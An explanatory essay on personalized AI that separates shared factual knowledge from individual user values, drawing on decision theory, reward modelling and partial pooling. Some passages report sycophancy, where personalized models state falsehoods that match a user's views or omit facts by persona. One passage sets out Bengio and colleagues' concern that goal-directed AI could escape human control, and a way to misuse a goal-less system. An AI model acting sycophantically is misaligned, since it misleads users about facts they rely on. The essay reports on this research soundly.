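# Separating shared world knowledge from individual values in personalized AI

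## What it means to separate knowledge from values

A personalized AI system adapts its answers to the person using it. One way to build such a system is to combine a shared component, which holds factual knowledge and skills, with a separate component for each user, which records what that person values. The appeal is largely practical, since whatever the developers teach the system about medicine or tax law benefits every user, and a new user has to supply only information about their own values.

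A medical choice shows the division at its cleanest. Two patients have the same disease and the same two options. A treatment restores full health with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the patient disabled, while a drug gives certain but partial relief. Both patients rate full health at 1 and disability at 0. Patient A rates partial relief at 0.6 and patient B rates it at 0.8. The standard rule for choices of this kind is to maximize expected utility, which means multiplying the worth (the "utility") of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products:

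EU(act) = Σ p(state) × u(outcome of the act in that state)

The treatment's expected value is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 for both patients. The drug's is 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B. So A should take the treatment and B should take the drug, even though they agree on every fact.

A doctor advising both patients needs to look up the success rate only once and get one number from each patient. The two kinds of information also change independently. If a new trial found a success rate of 0.55, both patients should take the drug, and if it found a rate of 0.85, both should take the treatment. In either case, the doctor could revise the advice without asking the patients more questions.

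The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the usual way to obtain numbers like 0.6 and 0.8, a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926. It looks for the gamble that the person considers exactly as good as the outcome in question. A's 0.6 means that A would be indifferent between partial relief and a gamble with a 60% chance of full health and a 40% chance of disability. For B, the chance of full health would have to be 80%. The endpoints of the scale are a convention. If disability were set at 1 and full health at 5, partial relief would be worth 3.4 to A and the treatment 3.8, and A would make the same choice. For the same reason, the numbers can't be used to compare one patient with another. Both rate full health at 1, but A may dread disability while B merely dislikes it, and the scale would not show that difference.

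### Savage's theorem

The probability in the example was given. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern also took probabilities as given when they axiomatized expected utility in 1944. In a 1954 book, Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone. In his framework, states are the features of the world that a person is uncertain about and cannot control, and outcomes are the things that matter to the person. An act assigns an outcome to every state. People have beliefs about states and desires about outcomes, so the framework keeps knowledge and values separate from the start.

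Savage then placed conditions on a person's preferences among acts. The person must be able to rank all acts, without cycles. If two acts lead to the same outcome in some event, that event must not affect the choice between them. The ranking of outcomes must not depend on which state is actual, and the size of the prize must not affect which of two events the person considers more likely. Savage also added two technical conditions. Anyone who satisfies all of these conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility with a single probability function and a single utility function. The utility function is fixed except for the choice of zero and unit.

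A person's preferences can reveal their beliefs. Suppose someone can choose between winning a prize if a coin lands heads and winning the same prize if it lands tails. The prize is equally desirable either way, so they would prefer to bet on heads only if they thought heads more likely. Savage's conditions extend this reasoning to every event.

The words "as if" leave open whether the derived functions describe a person's actual beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* record the objection that someone could satisfy every axiom while the functions had little to do with either, but add that inference to the best explanation favours taking the functions at face value. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, separates realists, who take utility to be a real psychological quantity such as strength of desire, from constructivists, who take it to be a convenient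 summary of preferences. On the realist view, a user component can be right or wrong about what somebody wants, whereas on the constructivist view it can only fit that person's preferences well or badly.

### How language models learn from preferences

A language model contains no labelled lists of probabilities or utilities. Developers first pretrain it on a large body of text, adjusting it to predict the next token (a word or part of one). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares how two models respond to the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. A pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 continues with George W. Bush, followed by unrelated scraps of web text. Tülu 3, a model with further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both outputs contain the fact, but the further training has changed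 how the model presents it.

Much of that further training uses preference data, which are records of which of two or more answers a person chose. In the classic method, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022, developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on questions paired with good answers. They then collect comparisons between answers and use them to train a reward model, which scores any answer by how much people are predicted to like it. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

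The stages of training are a poor guide to where knowledge ends and values begin, because training after pretraining can also improve a model's abilities. *LIMA*, a paper on fine-tuning with small datasets, proposed that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it only which format to use. That is close to saying that knowledge comes from pretraining and values from preference data. Lambert thinks this is wrong. Developers can train a base model by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and find that it does better on a range of reasoning tests. The share of computing that goes into such training has also grown. DeepSeek's R1 model used about 147,000 GPU hours for reinforcement learning, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model, and by 2026 single experiments on how to scale up this kind of training could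 take up to 100,000 GPU hours.

The reward model rests on an assumption about how people choose, the logit choice model (with two options, the Bradley-Terry model). It gives the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ as

P(y over y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score, or reward. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, just as the zero point was arbitrary for the patients. But the unit now matters, because larger gaps mean more consistent choices. Patient A's options differ by 0.1 in expected utility, so if we used those utilities directly as scores, the formula would give A only a 52% chance of choosing the treatment.

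Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For each comparison, the developers compute a penalty, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and adjust the reward model to reduce the average penalty. The penalty is about 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower.

Nothing in the formula refers to the person who made the choice. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) explain that the method therefore models the average opinion among users, which is equivalent to assuming a single user with the population's average preferences. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, likewise express the preference that developers currently train on as an average of everyone's personal preferences. This is complete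 pooling, in which one set of preferences has to fit everyone's data.

Complete pooling is sensible when people mostly agree, but it leaves many users dissatisfied when they do not. Suppose 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Barreto and colleagues observe that a system that cannot distinguish between users can give everyone the majority's answer, which leaves 49% dissatisfied every time, or mix the answers in proportion, which leaves everyone dissatisfied about half the time. A system that knew which user it was serving could satisfy them all.

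The fitted reward also fails to distinguish a divided population from an almost indifferent one. A 51–49 split yields a gap of about 0.04 between the two scores, and the method would fit the same gap if every person were almost indifferent. With equal numbers of patients like A and B, all choosing firmly, the reward model would score the treatment and the drug the same, which would be wrong for both kinds of patient. Gârbacea (2026) argues more generally, in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, that such training serves an "average user" who may not exist.

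To improve on the standard method, Barreto and colleagues need only an anonymous label for the rater who made each comparison. Developers often already have these labels from collecting the data, but the standard method doesn't use them.

### Separate in theory, in the data or in the network

"Can knowledge and values be separated?" runs together at least three questions, and evidence on one of them does not settle the others.

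One question is whether beliefs and values are distinct in theory. They are in the two-patient example, and Savage's theorem extends this to anyone whose preferences obey its axioms. Real users fit the theory less neatly, and researchers use the terms loosely. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that work on alignment rarely distinguishes explicitly between values and preferences. InstructGPT's developers, for instance, combined annotators' feedback on whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless into a single reward, though honesty depends at least partly on facts. Values and preferences also differ, since a taste for short answers is a preference that few people would call one of their values.

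Preference data alone may not be enough to tell beliefs and values apart. In statistical terms, they may not be identifiable, meaning that no amount of such data would determine them uniquely. When a rater compares two pieces of advice, the reward for each corresponds to the whole expected utility of following it, which already combines the rater's beliefs and values. If B had believed that the treatment works nine times in ten, B would have chosen it, and the recorded choice would be the same as A's. Savage's theorem avoids this problem by assuming preferences over far more acts than any set of ratings contains.

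Ratings of chatbot answers depend on more than the user's beliefs and values. Gârbacea lists the type of task, the user's expertise, cultural norms and temporary circumstances such as urgency. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) examines conversations from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers and explained their ratings. It uses only conversations in which the instructions had steered people toward values or controversial subjects. A language model sorted the explanations by the reasons they contained, including fluency, factuality, safety and helpfulness. Only 11.4% explicitly gave agreement with the user's values as a reason, and the share did not rise steadily as the competing answers diverged more in the values they expressed. Values may have influenced more choices than that, because people do not always state their real reasons. Even so, a user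 component fitted to these ratings would largely learn what each person considers a well-made answer, although the conversations were chosen for their bearing on values.

The remaining question is whether the trained network stores what it represents about the user separately from what it represents as fact. If the two are entangled, changing one also changes the other. Theory cannot settle this question, because a developer could have a sound distinction and fully informative data and still end up with a network that mixes the two. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that personalized models sometimes answer factual questions with falsehoods that match the user's history, and attributes this to entanglement.

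### A test for the network

One can test for entanglement by changing only the user component. Answers to factual questions should stay the same, and only recommendations should change. The system should tell both patients that the treatment's rate of restoring full health is 0.7, but recommend the treatment to A and the drug to B. A system that told B the rate was 0.6 would fail the test, even though its recommendation to B would still be correct, and B would have no way of noticing the error. One common form of this failure is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user or mirror their views at the expense of accuracy.

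Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, state that a system may adapt its phrasing and complexity to the user, but its factual content should not depend on who is asking. They test this by placing a short self-description before questions with a single verifiable answer. For example, they paired a question about which university the biologist Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine at with descriptions of a high school student working on a science project, a historian of medicine, and a conspiracy theorist who thinks that powerful institutions have manipulated academic records. They used two classifiers to screen out questions that might be matters of opinion, and measured how accuracy changed from one persona to another. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (2025) uses a related criterion. It defines a robust model as one that stays accurate both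 when it is given the user's relevant preferences and when irrelevant ones are mixed in.

A system can mislead by omission even when everything it says is accurate. Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, audited six widely used models on advice about quitting smoking, using twelve personas and 2,880 responses. They recorded which of seven kinds of fact each response mentioned. Their standard is a "factual floor", a set of core medical facts that every user should receive whenever they are relevant, while tone and vocabulary can vary. By default, the models fell short of this standard. All six named prescription medications less often to teenage personas than to adult ones, by 32 to 67 percentage points. Five of the six gave fewer facts to personas claiming expertise than to novices. Claude Sonnet, for example, averaged 2.74 out of seven for personas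 claiming expertise and 4.17 for novices.

The teenage gap is not a clear failure, however. US guidelines do not recommend these drugs for minors, so some difference in the answers is right, and Yousefi and colleagues conclude that the floor should take age into account. They analysed a question about quitting during pregnancy separately for a similar reason. (The finding about experts is harder to excuse, since the same guidance applies to a pulmonologist and a postal worker, although the personas also differed in smoking history and the scoring relied on matching terms.)

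Age and pregnancy are facts about a user, not values. If the treatment in the opening example worked only half the time in patients over eighty, the shared component should take age as an input and give an eighty-five-year-old a figure of 0.5. A fair test therefore holds the person's circumstances fixed and varies only their values. Adding a persona to a question often changes both, and when it does, a difference between two answers is not by itself evidence of entanglement.

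The test also measures only behaviour, so a failure shows that information about the user affects the model's factual answers, but not where in the network this happens. A model that passes could still fail on questions the testers didn't think to ask.

### Three positions

To separate knowledge from values, some researchers, including Barreto and colleagues, propose learning a common set of reward features (qualities of an answer on which all users' rewards depend) from everyone's data, then fitting each user's own weights on them. Others propose partial pooling, a method long used in statistics, which estimates each person as a deviation from the population. The estimate for a user with little data starts near the average and moves away from it as evidence comes in. Sceptics argue that knowledge and values can't be separated, because people's values influence what they notice and believe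 as well as depending on how they understand the world. On this view, the shared component and the user component will each contain some knowledge and some values.

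## The case for one shared model and a small component for each user

Pooling data across people helps a system estimate facts much more than it helps it estimate each person's values. A treatment's success rate doesn't depend on who asks about it, so every patient's outcome is evidence about it. If the true rate is 0.7, separate estimates for each user, based on ten cases each, would typically be off by about 0.14, while an estimate from ten thousand pooled cases would typically be off by less than 0.005. Pooling helps much less in estimating how much patients A and B value partial relief, because they value it differently. Data from more patients would only make the estimate of the average more precise, and the average fits neither of them.

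Sharing the facts also lets a developer correct an error in one place, and the component for each user can then be very small. Barreto and colleagues adapted a reward model to 500 simulated users, and note that retraining all two billion parameters for each user would have been infeasible. Their main version needs 32 numbers per user, which can be fitted without a data centre.

### A reward built from shared features

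In their design, the reward that user h assigns to answer y, given prompt x, is a sum of products:

r_h(x, y) = φ₁(x, y) × w_h1 + … + φ_d(x, y) × w_hd

Each φ is the answer's score on one reward feature, and each w is the weight, possibly negative, that user h gives that feature.

The two patients fit this form exactly. The features are the probabilities that a piece of advice leads to full health, partial relief and disability, which are (0.7, 0, 0.3) for the treatment and (0, 1, 0) for the drug. The weights are the patients' utilities, (1, 0.6, 0) for A and (1, 0.8, 0) for B. Multiplying and adding gives the same expected utilities as before. New trial results would affect only the features, and the weights would change only if a patient came to value the outcomes differently. If learned features worked like this, all the knowledge would be in the shared component and all the values in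 the user component.

Barreto and colleagues learn the features from recorded choices rather than specifying them in advance. First they take comparisons from many raters, each with an anonymous label, and use the logit choice model to fit the features and all the raters' weights together. For a new user, they freeze the features and fit only that user's weights. This step is an ordinary logistic regression, which has no false optima for the fitting procedure to get stuck in, so a few dozen comparisons can be enough.

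Raters never have to explain their criteria, which is useful because people often can't, but the learned features have no names. Developers also have to choose how many features to learn. A model with too few can't represent how people differ, while too many can turn it into a separate reward model for every rater, with nothing to carry over to a new user.

Barreto and colleagues also generalize their 51–49 example. Let z be the probability that a particular user prefers the first of two answers. A system that can't distinguish between users can give them the answer they prefer at most max(E[z], 1 − E[z]) of the time, where E is the average over users. For a system that can distinguish between them, the limit is E[max(z, 1 − z)], which is never lower. The two limits are equal if every user picks the first answer 51% of the time, because personalization helps with differences between users,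 not with a user's own indecision.

### Why more raters help when more answers do not

The features have to suit people who gave no training data. Barreto and colleagues bound the gap between a model's average loss on the training data and its average loss over the whole population, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For m raters who each make n comparisons, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

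gap ≤ (1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within / n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ)

V_within measures how much the loss varies between comparisons for the same person, and V_between measures how much the average loss varies between people. Only V_within is divided by n, so collecting more answers per rater reduces its contribution but doesn't change that of V_between. The bound therefore levels off at a positive value as n grows without limit, but it falls to zero as m grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√m.

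As a hypothetical example, if δ = 0.05, V_within = 0.1 and V_between = 0.02, the bound is 0.061 with 100 raters making 10 comparisons each. Unlimited comparisons from the same 100 raters would lower it only to 0.053. With 1,000 raters making one comparison each, the same total as in the first case, the bound is 0.031. Pollsters face the same constraint, since a longer questionnaire doesn't make up for a small sample of people.

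Taken literally, the bound implies that the best use of a fixed budget is to collect one comparison per rater. But it applies to a given model and doesn't establish whether anyone could find good features from such data. A later section covers the conditions under which they can. Barreto and colleagues offer the bound as a guide to the trade-off, and accept that recruiting so many raters may not be feasible. A second result covers choosing the best model from a class, and adds a term that grows with the logarithm of the size of the class. A model that distinguishes between users comes from a larger class, so when all users agree, it needs more data and has no advantage.

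### What the experiments found

Barreto and colleagues used simulated users so that they could control how much the users disagreed. They defined 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length, its share of adverbs and its share of synonyms for words in the prompt. Each simulated user either liked or disliked each property, which allows 8,192 possible users. The simulated users labelled about 61,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The researchers did not give the model the 13 properties, so it had to learn its own features.

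After 10 comparisons from each new user, the model predicted 70.5% of their choices on fresh pairs, compared with 62.6% for a standard reward model that treats everyone alike. With 30 comparisons it reached 76.6%, and with 90 it reached 79.0%. It did worse than the standard model when users had supplied only one comparison (54.8%) or five (58.9%). The model fits a new user's weights from that user's answers alone, and five answers are compatible with many combinations of 13 likes and dislikes.

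Another comparison tests whether the raters' labels matter. Barreto and colleagues took the standard reward model, trained without these labels, and refitted only its last layer to each new user. That gave 62.9%, hardly better than no personalization. The features learned from pooled choices had apparently lost the differences between people, so reweighting them could not recover those differences. Two large language models of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when shown 10 of a user's past choices in the prompt. They seem to have applied their own ranking of the answers instead of the user's.

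These simulated users suit the method unusually well because their preferences are weighted sums of common features, as the method assumes. Barreto and colleagues therefore also tested it with existing reward models, each trained on human choices, in place of the simulated users. The method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. The researchers suspect its advantage would be larger with individual people, since each reward model already averages over a group, but they did not test this.

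They also used the personalized reward to choose among up to 40 answers that a language model had already written. The personalized model's choices scored higher than the standard model's under the users' own scoring rules, and the gap grew with the number of candidates. Barreto and colleagues see this method as a safeguard because, if the language model writes only accurate answers, the user's weights can alter style and emphasis but can't introduce a falsehood. This does separate the two components, but only if every candidate is accurate. If three of the 40 answers understated the treatment's success rate and ranked highest under the user's weights, the system would show one of those three. Barreto and colleagues therefore ask that data collection distinguish real disagreement on subjective matters from the denial of facts.

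### LoRe and PAL

Other groups arrived at similar designs at about the same time. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a reward model that others trained and keeps it frozen. The frozen model turns each prompt and answer into a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding. LoRe learns a small set of directions in the embedding space, the "reward basis", and describes each user as a weighted mixture of them. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so to represent a user who dislikes what others like, the basis has to contain another direction that runs the opposite way.

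*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses an older idea from psychology, the ideal point. It places answers in a space where similar answers lie close together, and represents the user as a point in the same space. The closer an answer lies to that point, the more the user likes it. This suits preferences for a moderate amount of something, such as a liking for answers of medium length. A weighted sum can express the same preference only if one of the learned features already peaks at medium length. To reduce the data needed, PAL builds every user's point as a mixture of a few shared prototypes, so it has to learn only the proportions for a new user. A second version makes the point depend on the prompt, and Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of their formula.

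Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with PAL, a single reward model trained on everyone's data, and VPL, which uses a neural network to compress a user's past choices into a code. The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly for users who were not in the training data.

| Dataset | Comparisons per new user | One reward model for all | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
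| PersonalLLM, very diverse users | 9 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 93.3 |
| PersonalLLM, nearly uniform users | 9 | 93.1 | 92.8 | 91.8 | 96.1 |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | 64.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 66.7 |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 71.0 |

Each artificial user in PersonalLLM is a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, which is exactly the structure LoRe assumes. The Reddit data come from 40 paid annotators, 20 of whom served as new users, and LoRe's lead over the single reward model is only 2.4 points. On PRISM, which has 643 new users from many countries, the lead is 10 points. A lead that large is surprising after so few comparisons, given that the model of Barreto and colleagues did worse than its baseline with five comparisons. LoRe's restriction on the weights may help, since a mixture of sensible rewards can't be badly wrong. But the ranking may not carry over to other settings.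 In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), VPL was the strongest of four such methods, including LoRe and PAL. The independent comparisons are evaluated in a later section.

Chen and colleagues report much larger gains for PAL on a version of the Reddit data in which the majority always prefers the longer summary and the minority the shorter one. After 10 comparisons from each new user, PAL predicted 91.6% of their choices, while an earlier personalized method predicted 55.3%. But the earlier method gives all new users the same profile, and the two groups differ in only one visible way. On pairs of images that the researchers had tinted red or blue to suit two invented groups, PAL scored 95.2% and a single reward model scored 75.4%.

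On ordinary image preferences, PAL scored 70.5%, compared with 68.0% for the best existing model, and trained about 6 million parameters, while that model had nearly a billion. But PAL also beat existing models with only one prototype, which gives every user the same ideal point, so personalization can't explain that gain. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the data, because annotators given strict instructions mostly reflect the preferences of whoever wrote the instructions.

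Chen and colleagues' theory supports the same conclusion as Barreto and colleagues' work about what a shared component needs. For a simplified version of PAL, they bound the error for new users by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as more people take part in training. The second shrinks as the new user makes more comparisons, and depends on the number of prototypes rather than the much larger size of the embedding. This is the mathematical case for sharing, since the part that needs the most data is learned from the whole population and only a few proportions have to be learned from each user. However, the first term is small only when the number of people in training far exceeds the square of the embedding's size. For an embedding of 1,000 numbers, that means well over a million people, and PRISM has 1,500. When PAL works with fewer people than this, the theorem doesn't explain why.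 Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that PAL, once trained, can't represent a person whose ideal point lies outside the region that the prototypes span.

Researchers continue to build on this design. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers a probability distribution for each new user and derives the user's weights from it. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) separates the parts of the reward that users share from those on which they differ. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) applies shared features and individual weights to image generation without changing the image generator.

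### Sharing knowledge as well as reward features

None of these methods separates knowledge from values in the sense of the two-patient example. They share reward features across users, but the training does not push those features to represent the probabilities of outcomes. If most raters wrongly believed that the treatment works nine times in ten, the training could produce a feature that rewards recommending it, and the error would affect every user's reward. If only one user believed this, the error could end up in that user's weights. The system's knowledge of the world is mostly in the language model that writes the answers and the pretrained network that reads them. Two further lines of work try to separate that knowledge directly.

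Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, asked what would happen if one could combine the pretraining of a large model with the fine-tuning of a small one. Their method, emulated fine-tuning, starts from an identity. For any possible next word,

log P(fine-tuned) = log P(base) + [log P(fine-tuned) − log P(base)]

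The term in brackets, which they call the behavior delta, records how fine-tuning changed the model's predictions. They compute it with a pair of small models and add it to the predictions of a large base model. With Meta's Llama 2 family, for example, they added the difference between the predictions of the 7-billion-parameter chat and base models to those of the 70-billion-parameter base model.

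They illustrate the idea with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the large base model gives probability 0.4 to Paris (the right answer), 0.1 to New York, and 0.5 to 1955, his birth year, which doesn't answer the question. The small base model lacks the information to favour either city, so it gives them 0.25 each and the year 0.5. The small chat model also lacks that information, but it has been fine-tuned to answer the question asked, so it gives each city 0.45 and the year 0.1. Fine-tuning therefore multiplied the probability of each city by 1.8 and that of the year by 0.2. Applying those factors to the large base model gives 0.72 for Paris, 0.18 for New York and 0.1 for the year, which combines the large model's knowledge of the birthplace with the small chat model's tendency to answer the question asked.

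Mitchell and colleagues tried this on three families of models, using everyday requests and questions from a Reddit forum, with GPT-4 as the judge. Combining a large base model with small-scale fine-tuning closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between a small fine-tuned model and a large one. Combining a small base model with large-scale fine-tuning mainly improved helpfulness. They could also blend a delta from helpfulness training with one from harmlessness training, and adjust the balance without retraining. A user component might work the same way, with a different blend for each person.

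The evidence for separation is that a delta from one model works on another, and that the two kinds of scaling improve different things. The identity alone doesn't show separation, because it holds for any pair of models. The division was only approximate, since large-scale pretraining also made answers somewhat more helpful. The experiments date from 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major source of reasoning ability, and a delta taken from a current model would contain a good deal of skill as well as style. The deltas also reflected how developers wanted models to behave for all users, and Mitchell and colleagues did not test one fitted to a single person.

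In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building the separation in from the start, with a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and pursues no goals in it. They propose this for safety, because they expect that highly capable systems with their own goals could escape human control. But the design is also the most thorough version of a shared component. It combines a world model, which generates causal theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability of any answer to any question.

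The world model weights each theory by how well it predicts the data and how short it is, with weight falling exponentially as length increases. The inference machine then averages over the theories. Suppose two theories are equally short and fit the evidence equally well, but one gives a proposed action a 90% chance of causing harm and the other gives it 10%. The averaged estimate should then be 50%. Bengio and colleagues argue that a model trained in the ordinary way could learn just one of the theories and output that theory's figure with unwarranted confidence.

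The design also distinguishes between whether a statement is true and whether someone made it. A language model learns only what people are likely to write. Bengio and colleagues use the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" as an example. Its appearance in the training data shows that someone wrote it, but whether it is true is unobserved, and the Scientist AI would infer that separately. This distinction matters for sycophancy. If patient B said that the treatment works six times in ten, such a system should treat the remark mainly as evidence of what B believes and still report 0.7.

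Current language models lack this structure because they learn to answer in a single process, without first building an explicit account of causes. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Go, whose rules fit on a page of code even though playing it well takes a large neural network. A system that has the rules can generate as many practice games as it needs. They expect knowledge in general to work the same way, so that a compact world model would generate most of the data that the inference machine learns from.

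People's values would enter only when someone acts on the probabilities. For instance, a system used as a guardrail would estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that chance exceeded a limit that people had set. Two hospitals could share the estimate and set different limits. But "harm" needs a definition, and Bengio and colleagues doubt that anyone can formally state the difference between right and wrong. They propose averaging over all plausible readings of a safety rule, which reduces the problem, but the estimate would still depend on values.

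The Scientist AI is also still a research plan. By 2025, researchers had tried the methods it relies on only for short theories in narrow domains. The near-term version would fine-tune an existing language model, so it would inherit that model's mixture of knowledge and imitation. Its lack of goals would also be easy to undo. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could repeatedly ask the system what an agent with some goal would do, and then carry out the answers. This is a crude way to attach a user component. To guard against it, they want a second copy of the system to screen the questions.

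### Limits that no user can change

A system with only two parts would serve any values its users had. Gârbacea argues for "bounded personalization", which adds a layer that is the same for everyone and that no user can change. She sorts behaviour into three groups. Developers can freely personalize style, tone, length, format and the assumed level of expertise. They should personalize answers on value-laden or sensitive topics, or for vulnerable people, only with safeguards such as transparency and user control. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection against harm to third parties must stay the same for all users, whatever they prefer.

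The underlying principle is that behaviour that affects other people should be universal, while behaviour that mainly affects the user can vary. Factual accuracy fits this principle poorly, because if the system gave B a false success rate for B's own treatment, most of the harm would fall on B. A better reason for keeping facts universal is the one given at the start of this argument, that the success rate doesn't depend on who is asking. The proposal is also cautious. The freely adjustable items nearly all concern presentation, and the moral and political values that a user component might be expected to record are in the group that needs safeguards.

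Reward features are one way to build the extra layer. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding handcrafted features for agreed standards such as safety and factuality, and a developer could give these the same weight for every user. But because the reward is a weighted sum, a user's strong preferences on other features could still rank an inaccurate answer first. A filter that removes inaccurate answers before applying the user's weights would prevent this, if it could recognize them.

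Gârbacea answers six objections. The simplest is that current models already satisfy hundreds of millions of people. She replies that these users have had no personalized system to compare with, and that high average satisfaction can hide a badly served minority. Others would improve reasoning and accuracy first. She replies that personalization doesn't compete with those goals, and that an explanation pitched at the wrong level fails its reader however capable the model is. Others doubt that personalization is affordable for billions of users. She points to systems that serve thousands of small per-user add-ons from a single graphics processor, and a few dozen weights per person would cost even less.

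A more serious worry is that if everyone had a different system, nobody could audit the systems or hold their makers to account. Gârbacea replies that the universal layer preserves the standards that matter, and that today's models already treat users inconsistently. The audit of advice on quitting smoking supports her second point, since models without deliberate personalization gave different facts to different personas. With an explicit boundary, auditors would at least know what should stay constant.

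The fifth objection is that preferences are too unstable to learn from. Gârbacea distinguishes lasting preferences, such as communication style, from those that rightly change with the situation, such as tolerance for risk. The second kind is a problem for the methods above, which give each user one fixed set of weights. A patient who accepts a gamble over a minor complaint may refuse one over a serious illness, and a single weight on caution would misrepresent one of those choices. Gârbacea reasonably concludes that the models need to be more sophisticated, but the user component would then need more data and lose some of the simplicity that makes it attractive.

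The last objection is that a detailed profile of someone's values can also be used to manipulate them. Gârbacea takes this seriously, and adds that a system might gradually shift people's preferences in directions that suit its owner. She first replies that imposing majority preferences on everyone is manipulation too. This doesn't remove the danger, because a system built for the average user has no information about individual weaknesses to exploit. More usefully, she proposes that users be able to see, correct and delete what the system has inferred about them. A separate user component makes the profile easy to delete, because it is all in one place. The profile is harder to see and correct when it consists of 32 weights on unnamed features.

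## Estimating each person as a deviation from the population

The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues fits a new user's weights from that user's answers alone, which works badly when there are only five answers. Many statisticians would instead start with the population's average weights and adjust them as far as the five answers justify. This approach sets no fixed boundary between what is common and what is individual. A person's estimate stays closer to the average when people differ less or when that person has given less data.

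Gelman and Hill (2007), in *Multilevel linear models*, introduce the method with 919 measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in homes across 85 Minnesota counties. Complete pooling would give every county the state average, so it can't show which counties have the most radon. No pooling gives each county the average of its own homes, which ranks Lac Qui Parle County highest in the state even though only two homes there were measured. No pooling tends to make places with little data look extreme, because a few unusual readings can dominate a small sample. Partial pooling gives each county an estimate between its own average and the state's, closer to its own when it has more measurements. The same three options exist for users and their ratings.

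### Common and individual, or knowledge and values?

Partial pooling relies on estimating how much people vary. The more they differ in how much they care about brevity, for example, the more each person's estimated weight on it depends on their own data rather than the population average. Complete pooling assumes that the variance between people is zero, so everyone gets the same weight, and no pooling assumes that it is infinite. Gelman and Hill see no reason, apart from convenience, to assume either extreme when the variance can be estimated from the data.

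The boundary can also shift as evidence comes in. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) applies partial pooling to the meanings of words. In its model, a speaker expects a new listener to use words as the wider community does, then adjusts to that listener during the conversation. When people repeatedly describe the same figure to a partner, "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" can become just "martini" within a few rounds. With a new partner, speakers go back to long descriptions. But if several partners in turn adopt the same short name, the modeled speaker begins to expect strangers to understand it too, and the private usage becomes a convention. The paper cites an earlier experiment, with only four groups of eight people, in which drawings made for later partners gradually came to resemble those agreed with earlier ones.

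This flexibility is a problem for anyone who wants to keep facts out of the user component. Partial pooling by itself separates what people share from how they differ, and the variance between people measures differences about facts as well as values. Suppose a system used patients' statements to estimate both the treatment's success rate and the worth of partial relief. If patients disagreed about the success rate, the system would estimate a separate rate for each of them, and so fail the test of giving everyone the same facts. A value that everyone shared, such as preferring health to disability, would have a variance near zero and end up in the common part. A developer could prevent the first result by fixing the variance for facts at zero, but that would bring back the fixed line.

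### How much to borrow

Suppose a system estimates one number for each person, such as how much they like detailed answers compared with the population mean, which we set at 0. People's true values have variance t. Each observation is the person's true value plus noise with variance s, so the average of n observations has noise variance s/n. The system estimates the person's value by multiplying this average by a weight w between 0 (complete pooling) and 1 (no pooling).

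The estimate can go wrong in two ways. Noise in the personal average contributes w² × s/n to the expected squared error. Pulling someone whose true value is v toward 0 adds (1 − w)² × v², and the average of v² across the population is t. So the average error is

w² × s/n + (1 − w)² × t

A larger w lets in more noise but pulls people less far from their true values. Setting the derivative to zero gives w × s/n = (1 − w) × t, and therefore

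w = t / (t + s/n)

This is the shrinkage weight. We get the same result by weighting each source of information by its precision, which is n/s for the person's own data and 1/t for the population.

Suppose t = 1, s = 4, and someone's personal average is 3. After 4 observations, s/n is 1 and w is 0.5, so the estimate is 1.5. If the average is still 3 after 36 observations, s/n is 1/9 and w is 0.9, so the estimate is 2.7. For someone with no data, the estimate is the population mean, 0.

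The ratio s/t is the number of observations that together count as much as the population mean. Here it is 4, and in the radon data it is about 5. Lac Qui Parle has only two measurements, so its own average gets a weight of roughly 0.27 and the state's average gets the rest.

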